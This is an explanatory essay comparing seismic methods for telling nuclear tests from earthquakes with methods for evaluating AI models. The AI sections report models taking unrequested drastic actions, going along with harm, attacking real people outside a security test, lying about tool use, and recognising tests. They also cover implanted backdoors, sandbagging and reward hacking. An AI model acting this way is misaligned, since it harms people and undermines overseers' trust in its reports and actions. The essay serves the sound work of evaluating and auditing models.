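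Below an mb of 4.5, source size no longer had an effect, so the separation depended on the type of movement at the source and on the rock. But the type of movement scattered the earthquakes more than it separated them from the explosions, so some small earthquakes could fall among the explosions. Stevens and Day predicted that comparing mb with Ms would separate most earthquakes from explosions, with some overlap at small magnitudes.

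Recordings from Nevada had looked more encouraging. A 1973 report from the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, *Discrimination among small magnitude events on Nevada Test Site*, used four stations within 500 km to extend the comparison down to about magnitude 3.5. Earthquakes, aftershocks of explosions and the collapses that follow some explosions all remained distinct from the explosions, and the groups did not seem to converge. Seismologists later extended the Ms scale to surface waves with a period of 7 seconds. According to *Evaluation of Short-Period, Near-Regional M_s Scales for the Nevada Test Site*, Ms can then be measured for a wider range of events than with the usual 20-second waves. Work on events from several regions suggests that the groups may eventually meet, but only at an Ms of about 1 to 2, depending on which regional wave is used to measure mb.

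The simulations and the Nevada recordings may both be right. By Stevens and Day's formula, halving the speed of P waves in the surrounding rock weakens an explosion's surface waves by about 0.45 magnitude units relative to its P waves, which makes the explosion easier to tell from an earthquake. Many Nevada tests took place in soft rock. A small test in granite would not have this advantage, so the Nevada result may not hold elsewhere.

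Stevens and Day's four causes do not include tectonic release, the escape of stress already in the rock. In the simplest case, the surface waves from the release directly oppose those from the explosion. If they are half as strong, they halve the combined wave and lower Ms by 0.3. If they are twice as strong, the combined wave is as large as the explosion's own but reversed, so Ms is unchanged. At three times the strength, Ms rises by 0.3, towards earthquake values. A simulation that omits tectonic release could therefore still give the right Ms, and only the reversed first swing, as in India, would reveal the error.

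A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions but not whether they hold. Stevens and Day could change one cause at a time and see how much it mattered, which nobody can do with a real earthquake. But running their programs more times would not have shown them that something was missing.

### Places with no explosions to calibrate on

Anderson and colleagues proposed a way to use simulations at sites with no explosion data, without trying to find the one correct simulation of each site. They fixed the density and P-wave speed at values for hard rock, which left four unknowns: the yield, the depth, Poisson's ratio (how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed) and the strength of the additional waves from rock damaged by the shock. Local geology, any history of testing at the site and the recorded signals limit the plausible values of each.

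They predict mb and Ms from a range of plausible combinations, then subtract the predictions from the observed values. If the event was an explosion, the remainder should be close to zero. They treat every event as an explosion until the evidence rules that out, which suits a monitor who worries more about missing a test than about a false alarm.

They also separate two kinds of error. Let τ be the typical error from the model's faults, which affects every station's reading of the event, and σ the typical noise at a single station. For an average over n stations,

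error² = τ² + σ²/n.

If τ is 0.2 magnitude units and σ is 0.3, the error is 0.36 with one station, 0.22 with nine and 0.20 with a hundred. It never falls below 0.2. An analyst who left out τ would become more confident with each added station, without justification. Tectonic release is not one of the four unknowns, so its effects would have to go into τ.

When they published the method, its validation on real events was still in progress. They claimed only that it had the potential to work in places without explosion data, which seems about right.

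Analysts can also deliberately enter wrong values to see how much they affect the result. In *Seismic Event Discrimination Using Two-Dimensional Grids of Regional P/S Spectral Ratios*, Fisk, Taylor and colleagues corrected the recording of an Arctic earthquake using a series of wrong magnitudes. The error would have had to be very large to make this earthquake look like an explosion. This check takes little effort, but it only works for inputs that the analyst has thought of.

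### Writing the prediction down first

With four unknowns to adjust, a modeller can make a simulation fit many recordings after the event. Agreement is much better evidence if the modeller committed to a prediction beforehand.

American scientists did this kind of modelling before two chemical explosions at Rock Valley in Nevada. *SPE Rock-valley-direct-comparison Chemical Explosions* (Ezzedine, 2025), a conference abstract, described the calculations for a charge equivalent to one ton of TNT at a depth of 1.8 km and one equivalent to ten tons at 1.7 km. The team knew the local geology from only three boreholes. They calculated the ground motion with and without the known faults, then repeated the calculation with random variations in the rock layers and fractures. They also simulated a hypothetical earthquake for comparison.

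Calculating how much the predicted ground motion varies with the geology gives a range, and the prediction can fail because the real motion may fall outside it. However, the abstract contains no predicted values, so outsiders could not use it to score the forecast. A recorded prediction is most useful when the modellers publish the numbers and the range is narrow enough that the result could fall outside it.

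### Simulated scenarios for AI models

AI developers also simulate events that have not happened, but they usually use a language model to generate them. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that tests one AI model by using another to simulate a situation around it.

A researcher begins with a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to explore, such as a model learning that its operators are about to shut it down. From this, an auditor model writes the tested model's standing instructions, plays the user, and makes up a result, such as the contents of a file, whenever the tested model uses a tool. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for deception, cooperation with misuse and other behaviours.

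Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seed instructions. Anthropic ran each with two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts for every model tested, and had three judges score them all. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds give a model an opportunity to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary. These scores therefore do not predict how often a model will misbehave in use.

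Unlike Petri, which explores widely, the related tool *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures a single behaviour in depth. It takes a researcher's description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and grades each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

Nobody knows the true rate of most such behaviours, so Bloom's developers tested it on model organisms, which are AI models deliberately given a flaw, in this case through hidden instructions. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten model organisms from the normal model. The exception was instructed to promote itself, but the normal model did so about as often. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

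These are good results for the grading. The scenarios are less dependable, since the results changed when a different model ran them. One model organism, instructed to become increasingly peppy, scored about six points higher than the normal model when other models ran the scenarios, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 ran them.

Seismologists can check many parts of a synthetic seismogram separately, using local earthquakes to test the path and laboratory samples to test the rock. In a basic Petri audit, one language model supplies the whole situation, and its mistakes may affect every transcript. In Anderson's formula, more transcripts reduce σ²/n but leave τ unchanged.

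Developers have begun to replace parts of the simulation with real components. Anthropic has since released Petri 3.0, which incorporates Bloom, and has handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. An add-on called Dish runs the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it, including the real standing instructions and tool definitions. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the auditor still simulates most of the tool results.

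### How realistic the scenarios are

One way to measure realism is to show a judge model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is real. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the test transcript. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real standing instructions, tool definitions and code. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on a programming task. The change did not significantly affect how often the tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated.

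The same materials barely helped in a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, because the event itself looked fake. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%, or 19.3% when they also used the real materials. The judge was also suspicious of genuine conversations in which users made harmful requests. Even a perfect simulation of a never-observed event might therefore look like a test, and there is no real transcript to compare it with.

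In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and chose the most realistic. This method raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Dish raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 in coding scenarios, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

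The more realistic scenarios also changed what the models did. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic scenarios did not provoke this, because they applied less pressure and usually gave the model someone to contact. Sonnet 4.6 became more likely to go along with harm that was part of routine work. A developer who had seen only the ordinary audits would therefore have worried about the wrong behaviours. Kissane and colleagues had found no clear change in cheating, so realism seems to matter more for some behaviours than for others.

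Greater realism can also make scores harder to interpret. When Anthropic made the temptations in Petri less obvious, some models missed them, so a lower score could mean that the model had not detected the opportunity.

Simulated users have similar problems. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) discusses a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared them with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. The AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. They made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones, so no single correction would fix the error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that the grading can also be off, because a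 fixed scoring rule may not match the customer's view of whether the task succeeded.

A simulation can start from a real event instead. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people outside a security test. They let the model continue from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was real. With all 16, it continued the attack in every run, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that doing so would harm a real person. A developer who had simulated only the question would have wrongly predicted what the model would do. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often.

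### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested simulated behaviour against real behaviour on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used the rate of each kind as a forecast. After the release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. The full study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

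For the GPT-5.4 release the forecasts ranged from excellent to badly wrong, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Content on violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall where there was a rise.

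Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts across several releases. In 13 cases of disallowed content where the real rate had changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and the difficult prompts in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The method did better than that assumption mainly when the change was large, which is arguably when a developer most needs a forecast.

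They also traced the source of the error by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors remained, so the main cause was the simulated environment, not a change in what users were asking. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Seismologists cannot run this check for a country that has had no explosions, because it requires the real event.

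The study also shows why the date of a prediction matters. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. It later corrected errors in the figures for comparison. For the claim that the method beats difficult prompts, the probability of a result this good by luck alone was 13% with the original forecasts, 0.6% with the April forecasts and 4.7% after the corrections. Williams and colleagues published all three, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the team's choices.

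Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act, because developers cannot safely let an unreleased model act on live systems. For coding work inside OpenAI, the team had another model simulate the tool results. When they gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, a judge could barely distinguish the simulated work from real work. It picked the simulated version as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%.

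Some evidence suggests that developers can predict where a simulation will mislead them. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran matching tests of AI agents in simulation and in real smart homes. They used physical trials to learn which conditions made a success in simulation likely to become a failure in reality, and fixed this risk profile before the evaluation. The profile then predicted failures on a route through the system that they had never measured physically, and did better than a simpler baseline in all eleven test sessions. Smart homes make this approach easier to test because researchers can check the predictions physically.

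Replayed conversations are weakest on rare and new events. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Researchers could oversample risky conversations and correct for it, but Williams and colleagues warn that this would not be enough if a new ability creates a risk that old conversations don't bring out. No stored conversation shows what a model does when it first gets real control of a power grid, so a developer still has to rely on invented scenarios to test that.

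## Running substitute experiments

The test ban forbids only nuclear explosions, so seismologists bury ordinary explosives, set them off and record the waves. These explosions can reveal what a simulation leaves out. A substitute experiment of this kind is a real, controlled event that resembles the missing one, and seismologists have also had to test that resemblance.

### Why a chemical charge can stand in for a nuclear one

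Nuclear and chemical explosions of the same energy are very different at the centre. A nuclear device releases its energy from a small volume in about a millionth of a second and vaporises the rock around it. A chemical charge fills a large room and takes about a thousandth of a second to detonate.

A distant seismometer responds to what happens far enough from the explosion that the rock flexes without breaking. Mueller and Murphy's source model replaces everything inside the radius where this begins with a pressure on the surface of a sphere. If a chemical charge produces a similar pressure there, the waves beyond it should be similar too. A wave at 10 Hz takes a tenth of a second to complete one cycle, so a millisecond's difference in how long the energy takes to come out hardly matters.

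The argument only works if the charge is compact and goes off all at once. American miners set off about 30 blasts of more than 50 tons on a typical working day in the early 1990s, but mining blasts make poor substitutes because they are mostly shallow and their firing is staggered.

### The Non-Proliferation Experiment

The largest check on the resemblance between chemical and nuclear explosions came in 1993, a year after the last American nuclear test. A team packed 1.29 million kg of a mining explosive, with an energy of about one kiloton, into a chamber about 15 m across and 5.5 m high, 390 m below the surface of Rainier Mesa in Nevada. Several nuclear tests of comparable energy had taken place within 500 m, in the same wet volcanic rock, so the waves from all the explosions crossed nearly the same ground. The US Department of Energy's *The Non-Proliferation Experiment* (1994) collects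 the first results.

Scientists then estimated the yield as if the explosion had been nuclear. A five-station network that had measured American tests for 30 years gave 1.6 kilotons. Comparisons with each of nine nearby nuclear tests gave estimates from 1.3 to 2.2 kilotons. Four stations run by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory gave 1.9 kilotons, and stress gauges close to the charge suggested at least two.

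A chemical explosion produces waves about as large as those of a nuclear explosion with up to twice its energy, presumably because more of the nuclear device's energy goes into heating and melting rock. Seismologists commonly use a factor of two. This is slightly high, since *Comparison of chemical and nuclear explosions* puts the chemical charge's energy at 1.1 kilotons, which would reduce the factors from the two networks to about 1.5 and 1.7. If amplitude is proportional to yield, a factor of two adds 0.3 to the magnitude, which is a small difference for most purposes.

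For a discriminant such as the P/S ratio, the balance between frequencies matters more than the overall size. The chemical explosion had a lower corner frequency than nearby nuclear explosions of the same yield. When Livermore's scientists instead compared explosions with similarly strong low-frequency waves, the spectra were almost indistinguishable. A monitor does not know the yield and can only compare signals of similar strength, so the chemical explosion would have looked nuclear. At a research station in Wyoming, a comparison of mb with Ms also placed it among the nuclear tests.

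The experiment also exposed an error in the simulations. One set of calculations correctly predicted that the chemical explosion would produce about 1.9 times as much long-period motion as a nuclear one, but its predicted corner frequency was two to three times too high. The modellers could correct the frequency only by making the rock unrealistically weak, which made the predicted long-period motion about three times too large.

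This single explosion in one kind of rock gave good reason to use chemical explosions to calibrate discriminants in new regions, but it could not show that the factor of two holds everywhere.

### What does not scale

Few experiments can afford 1,290 tonnes of explosive. To compare explosions of different sizes, seismologists use the scaled depth:

scaled depth = depth in metres ÷ cube root of the yield in kilotons.

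The formula uses a cube root because doubling every length gives eight times the volume of rock, so the same effect takes eight times the energy. A one-kiloton explosion at 120 m and a one-ton explosion at 12 m both have a scaled depth of 120 (depth in metres divided by the cube root of the yield in kilotons). The smaller explosion should produce the same pressures and speeds at a tenth of the distance and in a tenth of the time.

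Gravity does not follow this rule. For the small explosion to be a true miniature, gravity would have to be ten times stronger. At a typical rock density, the ground above presses on the one-kiloton device with about 30 times atmospheric pressure and on the one-ton device with about three times, while the strength of the rock is the same in both cases.

Suppose both explosions throw the top layer of ground upwards at one metre per second. In both, the layer rises about 5 cm and lands after a fifth of a second. Everything else happens over ten times sooner in the small explosion, so its layer lands much too late relative to the rest of the signal. A small shallow shot could therefore misrepresent this rise and fall, called spall, which is one of the proposed sources of an explosion's S waves.

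Containment has the same problem. The weight of the rock helps hold the gas down, and a small shot has much less weight above it at the same scaled depth. Even if the small shot leaks, a larger one might not. Chemical explosives also leave different gases behind. A month after the 1993 explosion, Livermore's measurements suggested that the cavity was still at about five times atmospheric pressure. None of that gas was radioactive, whereas some of the gas from a nuclear test would be. In place of the radioactive gas, the team used a cylinder of sulphur hexafluoride, an easily detected gas, left in the tunnel to trace how gas moves up to the surface.

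Burying a charge deeply for its size reduces the effects of the surface. These shots help researchers study how waves leave the source, but they provide little evidence about containment at ordinary depths.

### Ten explosions in two kinds of rock

Most nuclear tests in Nevada had a scaled depth close to 120, so there are few recordings of small or unusually deep tests. In *The Source Physics Experiment (SPE) Science Plan*, Snelson, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe Helium-1, a Soviet peaceful nuclear explosion buried far deeper than its size required. Its P/S ratio falls in the middle of the range for earthquakes, and they do not know why.

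The Source Physics Experiment is a series of chemical explosions in Nevada designed to fill this gap. The first two phases are complete.

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Wet granite | Dry alluvium (loose sediment) | Limestone and dolomite in a fault zone |
| Explosions | 6, from 2011 to 2016 | 4, in 2018 and 2019 | 2 planned |
| Charge, TNT equivalent | 0.09 to 5 tonnes | 1 to 50 tonnes | About 1 and 10 tonnes |
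| Depth | 31 to 87 m | 52 to 385 m | About 1,950 and 1,800 m |

Within each phase, the team fired all the charges in one hole and recorded them at the same stations. For two shots from one hole, the spreading, site and attenuation terms in the amplitude formula from the previous section are almost the same, so dividing one recording by the other leaves

amplitude of shot A ÷ amplitude of shot B = source A ÷ source B.

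The team did not need to know how the rock along the path affected the waves, and it could change one thing at a time. Two of the granite shots had nearly the same charge (about a tonne) and the same depth (about 46 m). The main difference was that the second went off in rock the first had already damaged.

Using both granite and alluvium let the team test whether explosions generate S waves by making blocks of rock slide along natural cracks called joints. The granite is full of joints, but the alluvium at the Phase II site is uniform and unfractured, so this sliding should not happen there. Because alluvium can weaken seismic signals by up to a factor of ten, the team made the Phase II charges ten times larger.

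Both phases produced S waves. Walter (2025), in *The Source Physics Experiment on Seismic Waves Generated by Explosions*, reports that sideways motion near the source was 20 to 30% as strong as the outward motion. Old recordings of nuclear tests show the same. Unfractured alluvium also produced S waves, so sliding joints cannot be the whole explanation, and Walter concludes that the mechanism varies with the rock. Within a few kilometres, the shaking between 1 and 10 Hz was about equally strong in all three directions. This suggests that waves scatter, and P waves turn into S waves, very soon after leaving the source.

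Pyle and Walter (2021), in *Exploring the Effects of Emplacement Conditions on Explosion P/S Ratios*, compared the shots' P/S ratios with those of nuclear tests. Many of the old recordings were unusable because the tests had been too strong for the instruments' settings, but four stations had enough good ones. At those stations, the ratios for the granite shots agreed closely with those of seven nuclear tests within 6 km. The ratios for the alluvium shots fell within the range of 54 nearby tests, but this is weaker evidence because that range was so wide.

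Pyle and Walter found only one usable nuclear test among small explosions recorded nearby, Hazebrook in 1987. It was about as large as the biggest charges in Phases I and II, and its P/S ratios were similar to those from both phases. Although Hazebrook took place in alluvium, its ratios generally agreed better with those from the granite shots, 4.6 km away, than with those from the alluvium shots, 7.6 km away. The path the seismic waves took may have mattered more than the material around the charge.

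Above about 4 to 6 Hz, the average ratios were similar for buried and surface explosions in both kinds of rock, and well separated from those of earthquakes. Pyle and Walter found no clear trend with yield or depth. They mention a very small depth effect, but in one place the deeper shots have the higher ratio and in another the shallower ones do, and the effect is too small to distinguish from the scatter. Individual ratios varied by a factor of about ten, and the average fell almost to the earthquake level at around 25 to 30 km from the source before recovering at 80 to 100 km. Beyond about 150 km, the granite shot had a consistently higher ratio than the alluvium shot at frequencies above 8 Hz, as strong rock had in earlier nuclear tests.

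These results also bear on Fisk's conjecture, which implies that the P/S ratio should be unreliable well below an explosion's corner frequency. The largest granite shot was equivalent to a nuclear explosion of about ten tons. If a one-kiloton test in the same rock had a corner frequency of 5 Hz, this shot's would be about 23 Hz for P waves and 14 Hz for S waves, ignoring the difference in depth. At 6 Hz it should therefore have looked more like an earthquake than a large test does, but it did not. The conjecture may have given analysts an unnecessary reason to distrust the ratio for small explosions, at least in Nevada.

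The standard source models predicted the waves badly. Walter, Pyle and colleagues (2012), in *Rock Valley Direct Earthquake-Explosion Comparison Experiment (RV-DC)*, found that for the first three granite shots, Mueller and Murphy's model predicted the corner frequency best but made the waves too strong. A rival model predicted their strength best but put the corner frequency too low. After both phases, Walter still found that existing models did not match the ratios between small and large shots. The experiments have therefore strengthened the case for trusting the P/S ratio while casting doubt on seismologists' explanations of it.

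One method that worked in granite failed in alluvium. Sandia National Laboratories reports that scientists could work out the size and depth of the granite explosions from low-frequency sound in the air, but the sound from the alluvium explosions had no predictive power. A team that had stopped after Phase I, the granite explosions, could easily have recommended the method for general use.

Pyle and Walter caution that their result may not generalize, because all the explosions were small and shallow, took place in one region and showed little sign of tectonic release. A larger or deeper explosion might behave differently.

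### An explosion where an earthquake has been

Comparisons between explosions and earthquakes usually mix the effect of the source type with the effects of depth and rock, and more shots in granite or alluvium cannot fix this. A nuclear test in Nevada was typically a few hundred metres deep, while a normal earthquake there is 5 to 15 km deep. Their signals may differ because an explosion pushes outward while an earthquake slides along a fault, but also because they started at different depths in different rock.

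In May 1993, an unusually shallow series of earthquakes struck Rock Valley, in the south of the test site. The largest had a magnitude of about 3.7 and was roughly 2 km deep. Walter and colleagues report that these earthquakes are harder to distinguish from nuclear tests than deeper ones are. Since Helium-1, a deep explosion, looked like an earthquake, the P/S ratio may partly reflect depth. Phases I and II showed no clear effect of depth, but they went no deeper than 385 m.

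Phase III will test this by firing charges near the source of one of those earthquakes. *The Rock Valley Direct Comparison Experiment* (Snelson, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes how seismologists have been putting instruments back at sites that recorded the 1993 series. The depth, the surrounding rock and the path to each station will then be nearly the same for both events, so differences in the recordings should come mainly from how each source moved the rock.

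Under the 2022 plan, the charges have scaled depths of about 15,000 and 6,600, compared with the usual 120. The team has to place them accurately. An early trial of the location method used distant stations and 12 old nuclear tests whose exact positions were known. The calculated positions were wrong by an average of 1,100 m and the depths by 200 m. Rock Valley has much closer stations, including one almost directly above the 1993 earthquakes.

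The charge also has to fit in a borehole. Walter and colleagues calculated that 25 tonnes in a hole one metre wide would form a column 32 m long, which is not the compact source the comparison needs. But in simulations of a 9 m column, the ground motion beyond about 20 m was essentially the same as from a sphere. The planned charges were originally 10 to 50 tonnes, but the largest is now about 10 tonnes.

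Drillers finished the first hole in June 2025, at a depth of 2,090 m. *The Rock Valley Direct Comparison*, by Pennington, Walter and colleagues, describes the cores, which crossed several faults, and plans for two observation holes and one hole for the explosives. Seismometers since lowered to about 2 km have recorded small earthquakes that began above them, which proves that earthquakes there can be very shallow.

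The explosions are still to come. *Observations of Seismicity in the Rock Valley Fault Zone, Southern NNSS* (Smith, Gochenour and colleagues, 2026) described them in the future tense on 30 August 2026. A month later, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel elsewhere on the Nevada site, but that was a different experiment, designed to study explosions in large cavities.

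Pennington and colleagues expect the charge to correspond to an earthquake of magnitude 1.5 to 2.5, so it will be closer in size to the aftershocks than to the main earthquake. An explosion in an active fault zone might also release stress in the rock, which would mix an earthquake source with the explosion. That would complicate the comparison, but it would also let researchers study this tectonic release with instruments close by.

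One of the project's stated questions is how to use earthquakes and local geology to predict an explosion's signal in a region with no earlier explosions. The team can answer this directly for one place, Rock Valley, because they can predict the signal before firing.

### Model organisms as substitutes

AI researchers use model organisms, which are deliberately flawed models, as a substitute for the dangerous event. Bloom's developers created the flaws in theirs with hidden instructions, but researchers can also train a flaw into the model. *AuditBench* (2026) lists earlier examples, including backdoors (bad behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger), pretending to accept training, tampering with rewards and deliberately underperforming on tests.

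In an auditing game, one group creates the model organism and other groups investigate it without knowing its flaw. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means pursuing whatever earns a high score in training, even if the developers didn't want it. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

The blinding makes this a better test than one where researchers look for a flaw they already know about. But with only four teams, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%, even if the teams were interchangeable. The experiment also can't measure a false alarm rate, because it used only one model, which was flawed. Measuring that rate would require teams to examine some normal models without knowing they are normal.

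*AuditBench* extends the approach to a varied collection of model organisms. It compares auditing tools across different hidden behaviours and ways of training them in. The tools include probes, AI agents that search for revealing prompts, and models that answer questions about another model's activations. Varying the training method is like firing the same charge in granite and in alluvium. If a tool finds a flaw only when researchers implanted it in one way, it may be detecting a trace of the training method. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the auditing game to deliberate underperformance, the behaviour that Yoo and Skapars's transferred probe detected worst.

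### Whether an implanted flaw resembles a natural one

The origin of a flaw arguably should not matter, because a probe reads the model's activations, not its training history. If two models hide the same fact from the same user, they may have to do similar things internally, even if only one of them was trained to hide it.

Seismologists can make the corresponding argument with more confidence because they know that, beyond a certain radius, the explosion's history stops mattering and the rock responds to pressure in a way they understand. Nobody has identified such a boundary inside a language model, and an implanted flaw could easily leave different traces from a natural one. Researchers usually implant a flaw with examples chosen to produce one behaviour. A flaw that arises in ordinary training is a by-product of many tasks, and it may show up only occasionally or be mixed with useful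 habits. Anthropic found that Claude was willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and this willingness probably developed alongside the persistence that makes a model good at long tasks.

Some model organisms are closer to natural flaws than others. In emergent misalignment, researchers train a model on a narrow task and it begins to misbehave much more widely. Nobody chose the wider misbehaviour, which makes it closer to a natural flaw, but the training that caused it is still artificial.

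Even if implanted flaws are easier to detect than natural ones, they could still be useful if researchers knew how much easier. The 1993 chemical explosion was not seismically equivalent to a nuclear explosion of the same yield, but seismologists could measure the difference and correct for it. AI researchers have no accepted correction factor for implanted flaws.

To measure how much model organisms inflate a detection tool's score, a developer could start with a natural flaw already on record, such as the tendency that led Mythos 5 to attack real people outside a security test. The developer would take a copy of the model saved before the tendency appeared and train the same behaviour into it. Both versions would then face the same scenarios and the same detection tools. They should misbehave about equally often, or a tool might score higher on one because it had more to detect. Another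 copy, trained for as long on harmless material, would show whether the tool was detecting the extra training rather than the flaw. If the tool still scored higher on the implanted flaw, the difference would be an estimate of the inflation. The developer would have to repeat this with several flaws and several ways of implanting them, because one comparison would not establish a general result, just as one explosion in volcanic rock would not show how explosions register in other kinds of rock.

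A test that compares the substitute with the real thing would correspond to the 1993 experiment. The Rock Valley design compares the dangerous event with an innocent one in the same place. For deception, that would mean collecting cases in which a model gives the same false answer in nearly the same conversation, sometimes by mistake and sometimes to deceive. Many probe tests compare lies with true answers, so a probe can succeed by detecting that an answer is false rather than that it is deceptive, much as a seismic discriminant might succeed by detecting an event's depth rather than whether it was an explosion.

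Unlike the Rock Valley team, the developer could repeat the comparison thousands of times without drilling. But the natural flaws in it would all be ones that somebody had already noticed. If those are the easiest to detect, the comparison will overstate how well the tools work on flaws that remain hidden. The scientists at Rainier Mesa did not have this problem, because the United States had fired all the nuclear tests in that tunnel and so knew about every one.

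## Testing on regions and scenarios left out of training

The scientists at Rainier Mesa compared explosions a few hundred metres apart. A monitor has to apply such results on other continents. The United States once did this so badly that it accused the Soviet Union of treaty violations that probably never happened.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union observed from 1976, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the yield of each Soviet test from its body-wave magnitude (mb). They derived the conversion from magnitude to yield using explosions of known yield, which were American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

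Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for the main American and Soviet test sites, with the yield Y in kilotons:

Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

Suppose a Soviet test registers an mb of 6.1. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69, or a yield of about 490 kilotons. The Kazakh formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.20, or about 160 kilotons. The Nevada formula would therefore make a test close to the limit look more than three times as large as the limit allows.

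The difference comes from the rock far below the test sites. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that the rock under Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The old, cold rock under Kazakhstan lets them through.

An American explosion had exposed the problem in 1965. Longshot, fired under Amchitka Island in Alaska, had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300. In effect this was a test on a region left out of the calibration, and the formula failed it. The French explosions had not revealed the error because the rock under the Algerian site resembles Nevada's in the property that caused it, as *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) points out. The sample looked varied because it came from two continents, but the sites were alike in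 that property.

In 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitors agreed that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction. It recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the adopted correction at 0.2 magnitude units, when there was already evidence for at least 0.4. Subtracting 0.2 from an mb of 6.1 still gives about 280 kilotons by the published Nevada formula. Subtracting 0.4 gives about 160. (The government's own formula was secret, so its figures would have differed somewhat.)

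From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Someone who fears missing a violation may reasonably prefer an estimate that errs high, but has to keep that bias in mind.

### Measuring the error without known yields

American seismologists knew too few Soviet yields to fit a new formula, so they looked for waves that don't pass through the hot rock. Surface waves, on which Ms is based, mostly pass above it. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions from both mb and Ms. With Nevada's formula, the yields from mb were three to four times as large as those from Ms. Subtracting about 0.35 from mb removed the disagreement for the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya, and subtracting 0.45 worked better for Semipalatinsk.

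Hot rock also slows P waves. Soviet bulletins had published P-wave arrival times at a station in Semipalatinsk for decades, and those times implied a correction of 0.45, give or take 0.02. Seismologists had thus confirmed the cause of the error with evidence that didn't depend on the strength of the waves.

Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that several large explosions after 1978 had yields of 155 to 195 kilotons. They thought the rock or small errors in the formula could account for this. The formula for Kazakhstan is not exact either. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* recalculated the magnitudes and gave mb = 4.48 + 0.79 × log Y, by which an mb of 6.1 would mean about 110 kilotons. Ringdal (1989) found a difference of 0.13 magnitude units between explosions in two parts of the Shagan River area, itself only part of the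 Semipalatinsk site. By the Kazakh formula, that difference changes the estimated yield by about half.

The Office of Technology Assessment therefore looked at the whole pattern of tests. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. About as many American explosions did too when analysts treated them the same way. Random error would produce such cases if both countries were testing up to the limit. The office concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance.

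### The Joint Verification Experiment

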